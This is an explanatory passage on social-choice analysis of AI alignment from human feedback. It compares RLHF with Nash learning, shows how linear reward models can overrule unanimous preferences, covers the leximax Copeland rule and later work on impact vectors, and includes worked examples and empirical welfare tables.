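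Nash learning only partly solves the problem of duplicate responses. Adding an exact copy of a response does not change the other responses' probabilities in a maximal lottery, but Halpern et al. warn that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, no matter how closely it resembles the original.

### How much welfare each method can lose

Gölz and his co-authors compare RLHF and Nash learning by their distortion, using the model of error-prone voters that Alipour and Goyal later applied to voting rules. A larger β again means voters make fewer mistakes.

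Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF becomes Borda's method and Nash learning becomes a maximal lottery. The limit for a maximal lottery is half the limit that Alipour and Goyal give for Borda's method. Gölz and his co-authors prove that no method can guarantee a lower limit than the maximal lottery's if each user makes only one comparison and there are many responses. They also give a limit for Borda's method, which is the square of the maximal lottery's. It is lower than Alipour and Goyal's for small β but higher for large β.

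| β | Maximal lottery | Borda, Gölz and colleagues | Borda, Alipour and Goyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 | 10 |

Borda's distortion is also at least about β when β is large, so in the worst case it loses about twice as much as a maximal lottery. Taking majority votes first would not obviously help, since Alipour and Goyal give the same limit for Copeland's rule as for Borda's.

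Some loss is unavoidable because strong preferences have too little effect on people's choices. Let β be 5, and suppose about 2.5% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The small group almost always picks a, and the large group picks it slightly less than half the time, so a wins exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses are also even. The win rates therefore don't distinguish a from the other responses, even though its average utility is 2.5 times as high.

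RLHF can do much worse when the developer limits how far the model may move from its starting point. An example adapted from a proof by Gölz et al. has three responses, a, b and c, and β = 10. One user in a thousand values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The remaining users value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Average utility is nearly 1 for c, about 0.1 for a and 0.001 for b.

Suppose c appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as a or b. It nearly always wins, but it loses to b in 0.10% of their comparisons and to a in only 0.06%, because b has a few devoted supporters. Comparisons with c dominate the data, so the reward model scores b above a, although people prefer a to b 73% of the time. This mistake is harmless if the language model can learn to write c. But if the starting model almost never writes c, and the limit on how far training can change the model keeps it that way, the choice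 is between a and b. RLHF then moves the model towards b, which is a hundred times worse than a. Nash learning would favour a, because it uses the direct comparison between the two.

In such cases, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. It can be unlimited even for a fixed β if the two responses in a pair are not chosen independently. Nash learning's distortion has the same limit as before, measured against the best model that moves no further from the starting point.

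These results are limited evidence against RLHF because the example needs annotators to spend most of their time on a response that the starting model hardly ever writes. That could happen if a developer reused comparisons of another model's responses, but not if the starting model wrote all the responses. Gölz and his co-authors leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons match what the starting model writes. In the title of a 2026 follow-up, Haghtalab and co-authors call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

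Rankings of the models themselves raise the same problem. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows people responses from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the answers. Its ranking is therefore close to Borda's, and depends on which pairs of models the site compares most often. Gölz and his co-authors are concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. They suggest testing maximal lotteries and Copeland's rule as alternatives.

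Better data may help more than a better voting rule. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a developer can't tell whether a population is indifferent between two responses or evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and his co-authors report that slightly richer data can fix this. Under suitable assumptions, a developer can learn how different types of people are distributed in the population by asking each annotator to make two comparisons or to pick the best of three responses. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

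## Reward models built to respect unanimity and majorities

If a reward model can give each response any score, training it on everyone's labels produces Borda's ranking, and training it on majority labels produces Copeland's. A real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters, so raising one response's score usually changes other scores too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can make a reward model score one response above another that everyone prefers, and they adapt Copeland's rule to prevent it.

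### Rankings that a linear reward can produce

In their model, a list of d numbers, called features, describes each response x. The reward is the dot product of these features with a list of weights θ:

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d

Training chooses the weights. Each person also ranks the responses by a dot product, using their own weights, which the developer doesn't know. Ge and colleagues call combining these rankings into one linear reward *linear social choice*. According to Halpern and colleagues, it corresponds to removing the final layer of a pretrained language model, using that layer's inputs as features, and training only a new final layer on people's choices. In many systems, training also changes the features.

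A linear reward can produce only some rankings. If length is the only feature, the reward can favour the longest response or the shortest, but never one of medium length. With two features and ten responses, at most 90 of the 3,628,800 strict rankings are possible. For each of the 45 pairs of responses, a line through the origin separates the weights that favour one response from those that favour the other. These lines create at most 90 regions, and all the weights in a region give the same ranking.

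### How a fitted reward can overrule everybody

Suppose four responses, a, b, c and d, differ in length and clarity, both measured relative to c. Two thirds of people give each extra word a weight of 1 and each point of clarity a weight of 4, so they rank the responses a-b-d-c. The other third want only short answers and rank them d-c-b-a. Everyone prefers d to c.

| Response | Extra words | Extra clarity | Fitted reward |
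|---|---|---|---|
| a | 200 | 100 | 0.86 |
| b | 100 | 100 | 0.54 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −2 | 1 | −0.004 |

If everyone labels every pair, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives each extra word a weight of about 0.0032 and each point of clarity about 0.0022, so the reward model ranks c above d. The other five comparisons largely determine these weights because they involve differences of about a hundred words or points. People agree only on the comparison between c and d, but its differences are too small to affect the weights much.

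A linear reward can make the same mistake with a gap much larger than 0.004. A response 200 words shorter than c and 100 points clearer would also be better for everybody, but the model would give it a reward of −0.41 and predict that 60% of people prefer c.

Ge and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is possible for a wide class of losses. The loss must be either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing as an error grows, and it must be possible to do better than a tie on a single comparison. The Bradley–Terry loss meets both conditions. Their proof starts with three responses that two groups rank in opposite orders, and finds the weights that best fit these rankings. It then adds a near-copy of each response. One copy differs from its original in a way that both groups prefer but that lowers its score under the fitted weights. If the copies are close enough to the originals,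 adding them hardly changes the weights, so the model ranks that copy below its original even though everyone prefers the copy.

The same examples violate *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the model to reproduce the majority ranking whenever the majority preferences form a ranking without ties and some weights can produce that ranking. Here the majority ranking is a-b-d-c, and the larger group's own weights produce it, but the fitted reward gives a-b-c-d.

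### Majority labels are not enough

Training on majority labels fixes the problem in the example. If some weights agree with every majority, scaling them up brings the Bradley–Terry loss arbitrarily close to zero. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and the loss on that pair is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Ge and colleagues use this argument to prove that training on majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency for essentially any loss that never decreases with error.

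Unanimity can still fail when no weights produce the majority ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule for linear rewards that uses only majority verdicts violates the Pareto condition for some profile. Their example has nine responses with four features each. Eight responses have 1 or −1 for one feature and 0 for the rest. The ninth has 1/5 for all four features and wins every majority contest.

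Any linear reward must rank some other response above the central one. The central response's reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is less than the size of the largest weight, and one of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that size. For each of those eight, Ge and colleagues construct rankings for five voters in which nobody prefers that response to the central one. The majority verdicts are the same in every case, so a rule that uses only those verdicts must give the same result in every case. Whichever response it ranks above the central one, all five voters prefer the central one in at least one case.

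Copeland's rule uses only the majority preference between each pair of options, yet it satisfies the Pareto condition when every ranking is available. The conflict between relying only on majorities and satisfying that condition arises because the reward model can produce only some rankings.

### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Ge and colleagues' solution is to give Copeland's rule one more piece of information, the list of pairs on which everyone agrees. They call the result *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, where PO stands for Pareto optimality. It works as follows:

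1. Calculate every response's Copeland score.
2. Keep only the rankings that some weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Give first place to the response with the highest Copeland score that comes first in at least one remaining ranking.
4. Keep that response in first place, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the bottom.

At least one ranking always survives the second step, because each person's own ranking qualifies. Here is a small case with two features and three people, whose weights are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (−2, −3):

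| Response | Features | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x | (2, −1) | 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| y | (−1, 2) | −1 | 5 | −4 | −1 |
| z | (−1, −1) | −4 | −4 | 5 | −3 |

Copeland's ranking is w-x-y-z, and w is the Condorcet winner. But the features of x, y and z add up to zero, so their rewards do too. The reward of w is always zero, so at least one of the other three must be above it unless all the rewards are zero. The algorithm therefore gives first place to x, which has the next-highest score. It can then put w second, y third and z last, which is person 1's ranking. Two of the three people prefer w to x, but w could not have been ranked first with any linear reward.

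The restriction to unanimous preferences makes no difference here, because the three people don't all agree on any pair. It never makes a difference with two features and an odd number of people. If everyone agrees on even one pair, one can order people by the direction of their weights so that, on every pair, the supporters of each response are together at one end. The median person is then in the majority on every pair, so the majority ranking is that person's own ranking, which the model can produce.

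With three features the restriction can matter. Suppose each of three people cares about a different feature, so that the features are also their utilities:

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| v | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| x | 6 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| y | −2 | 6 | −3 | −2 |
| z | −3 | −3 | 6 | −4 |

Again w cannot come first. Without the restriction, v could come first even though everybody prefers w to v, because the weights (−1, −1, −1) would reward the opposite of what each person wants. With the restriction, v must stay below w, so x comes first and the final ranking is x-w-v-y-z.

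Ge and colleagues prove that the algorithm satisfies four conditions:

- **Pareto.** It never reverses a unanimous preference, because it discards every ranking that does.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** It returns the majority ranking if the model can produce it, because that is then Copeland's ranking.
- **Majority consistency.** If more than half of people rank the same response first, that response wins. It has the highest Copeland score, and its supporters' own rankings show that the model can put it first.
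- **Winner monotonicity.** Moving the winner up somebody's ranking cannot cost it first place.

The algorithm fails reinforcement for whole rankings because Copeland's rule does. Kemeny's rule, limited to the rankings a linear reward can produce, still satisfies reinforcement but violates Pareto. Adding the same restriction as above makes it satisfy Pareto but fail reinforcement.

### What it would take to use

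For each place in the ranking, the algorithm checks which remaining responses could go there. Each check uses a linear program to search for weights that give the required order. Ranking a hundred responses takes at most 5,050 checks, which is easy, but ranking a million could take about 500 billion, so a developer would have to find a shortcut or apply the rule to a small sample.

The algorithm needs the majority's preference for every pair and a list of the pairs on which everyone agrees, but not everyone's full ranking. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample of people, or fitting weights to each person's answers and using them to predict that person's other answers. Majorities are much easier to estimate than unanimity. If 1% of a population disagrees with the rest about a pair, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen annotators will all agree. And if everybody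 agrees but each annotator gives the wrong label 2% of the time, 100 annotators will be unanimous in only 13% of cases.

Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not train a model with the rule. The two later studies discussed below take different approaches and did not train a model with it either. So far, the rule is mainly useful as proof that a linear reward can satisfy all four conditions.

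### Richer rewards and better data

Unanimity is more realistic with fewer voters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) therefore treats principles as the voters, much as other work has done with moral theories. A judge might compare responses separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The three comparisons can easily agree, and it would be hard to defend a reward model that gave a higher score to a response that was worse on all three.

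Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure as a competition among comparisons to influence the model's weights, which disagreement keeps small. When voters disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two rewards raises the training loss whichever response is ahead. Common kinds of comparison, and comparisons between responses that are far apart, have the most influence on how the model uses its limited weights.

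Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail for more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree, even if the voters' own preferences are linear. For degree d, their example needs three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. They position the responses so that one linear function fits the comparisons the voters disagree on as well as any scores could, and no other polynomial of that degree does. This function misranks two nearly identical responses whose order the voters agree on.

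They prove a similar result for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width above one. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers. But each example is tailored to a particular size of model, and a larger model could assign any scores to the same responses. The theorems are therefore weak evidence about how often large reward models contradict unanimous preferences.

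Changing the data is another option. A linear voter's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their features. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions evenly and every difference has the same length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward fitted to such data respects unanimity, even for pairs outside the data, provided that at least two voters' weights point in different directions. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many others. If the fitted weights opposed a direction that every voter liked, tilting them towards it could bring them closer to all the voters' weights at once and so reduce each voter's part of the loss.

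The developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. In the example with length and clarity, this alone puts d above c. But it also makes the weight on the length feature negative, so b moves above a, even though two thirds of people prefer a.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with their ideal data, and they question whether it is desirable in that setting. If 51% of voters had one set of weights and 49% had another, the condition would require the model to follow the 51% completely, so it is open to the old objection that it ignores the size of majorities.

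Covering all directions evenly is harder, because a language model may represent each response with thousands of features. Developers might have to reweight their comparisons or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons this would take.

### Adding up people's weights

Another way to respect unanimity is to average people's estimated weights, as the voting system for self-driving cars did. If everyone's weights rank x above y, the average weights do too. In the example with length and clarity, the average weights are 1/3 per word and 8/3 per point of clarity, which puts d above c.

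Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, turn this approach into a linear optimisation problem. They consider a model that will face many choices between two options, and measure each person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for that person, on average, than tossing a coin. Welfare depends on the model's weights in a complicated way, so they work with an *impact vector*, ψ. For each choice, they subtract ½ from the probability that the model picks the first option and multiply the result by the difference between the two options' features. ψ is the average of these products over all the choices.

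Each person's welfare is the dot product of their own weights with ψ. For a finite list of choices, the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides. Maximising total welfare means finding the point of this shape that is furthest in the direction of the average weights.

Suppose half of a model's choices are whether to add a unit of one feature, and the other half are whether to add a unit of a second. Ann's weights are 5 and 1, and Bob's are −2 and 1. Total welfare is highest if the model always adds the unit, so that ψ = (¼, ¼). Ann's welfare is then 1.5 and Bob's is −0.25, so Bob would prefer a coin toss. Requiring Bob's welfare to be at least 0 adds one linear constraint. The best model now adds the first feature only 75% of the time it has the choice, which lowers Ann's welfare to 0.875 and raises Bob's to 0.

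In this framework, ordinary RLHF gives each person the same average welfare as picking a random annotator for each choice and following that person's answer, provided that training and use involve the same choices in the same proportions. This is true even when the reward model gets particular pairs wrong, as with c and d. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that if annotators' labels contain no random error, RLHF is "unanimous", meaning that it does what everyone wants when all their preferences are identical. This condition is much weaker than Pareto, so their result doesn't conflict with Ge and colleagues' result.

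Letting a randomly chosen person decide gives nobody a reason to lie, but it can lose almost all the available welfare if a few people care intensely and the rest hardly care. To see how much welfare it loses in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues used recorded choices about who should receive a kidney, where 412 Food Rescue should send food, which language-model response is better, and whom a self-driving car should save. They estimated people's weights and calculated what different methods would choose, but did not train a language model.

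| Data | People in prediction test | Choices predicted correctly | Average majority margin | Welfare lost if a random person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 2,387 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 19 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Self-driving cars | 200 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The margins here are proportions, so 0.66 means the average majority was 83% to 17%. The loss is the shortfall from the highest possible total welfare, and it was smaller where people agreed more.

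For language-model responses, RLHF, a random decider, and even the method that maximises total welfare each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum prevented this but reduced average welfare, and most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

The kidney results are the most reliable. Adding the squares of the features raised accuracy only from 87.8% to 89.1%, and a model that ignored them would lose 1.1% of welfare. The self-driving car results are much weaker. The fitted weights had an average log loss of 1.005, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting a 50% chance for every choice. The estimated 41.8% welfare loss therefore depends on preferences that the weights predicted poorly.

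All the welfare totals also use the consistency of each person's answers to put preferences on a common scale, as the earlier voting system for self-driving cars did. If two people have the same values but one answers carelessly, the careless person gets smaller estimated weights and counts for less in the totals.
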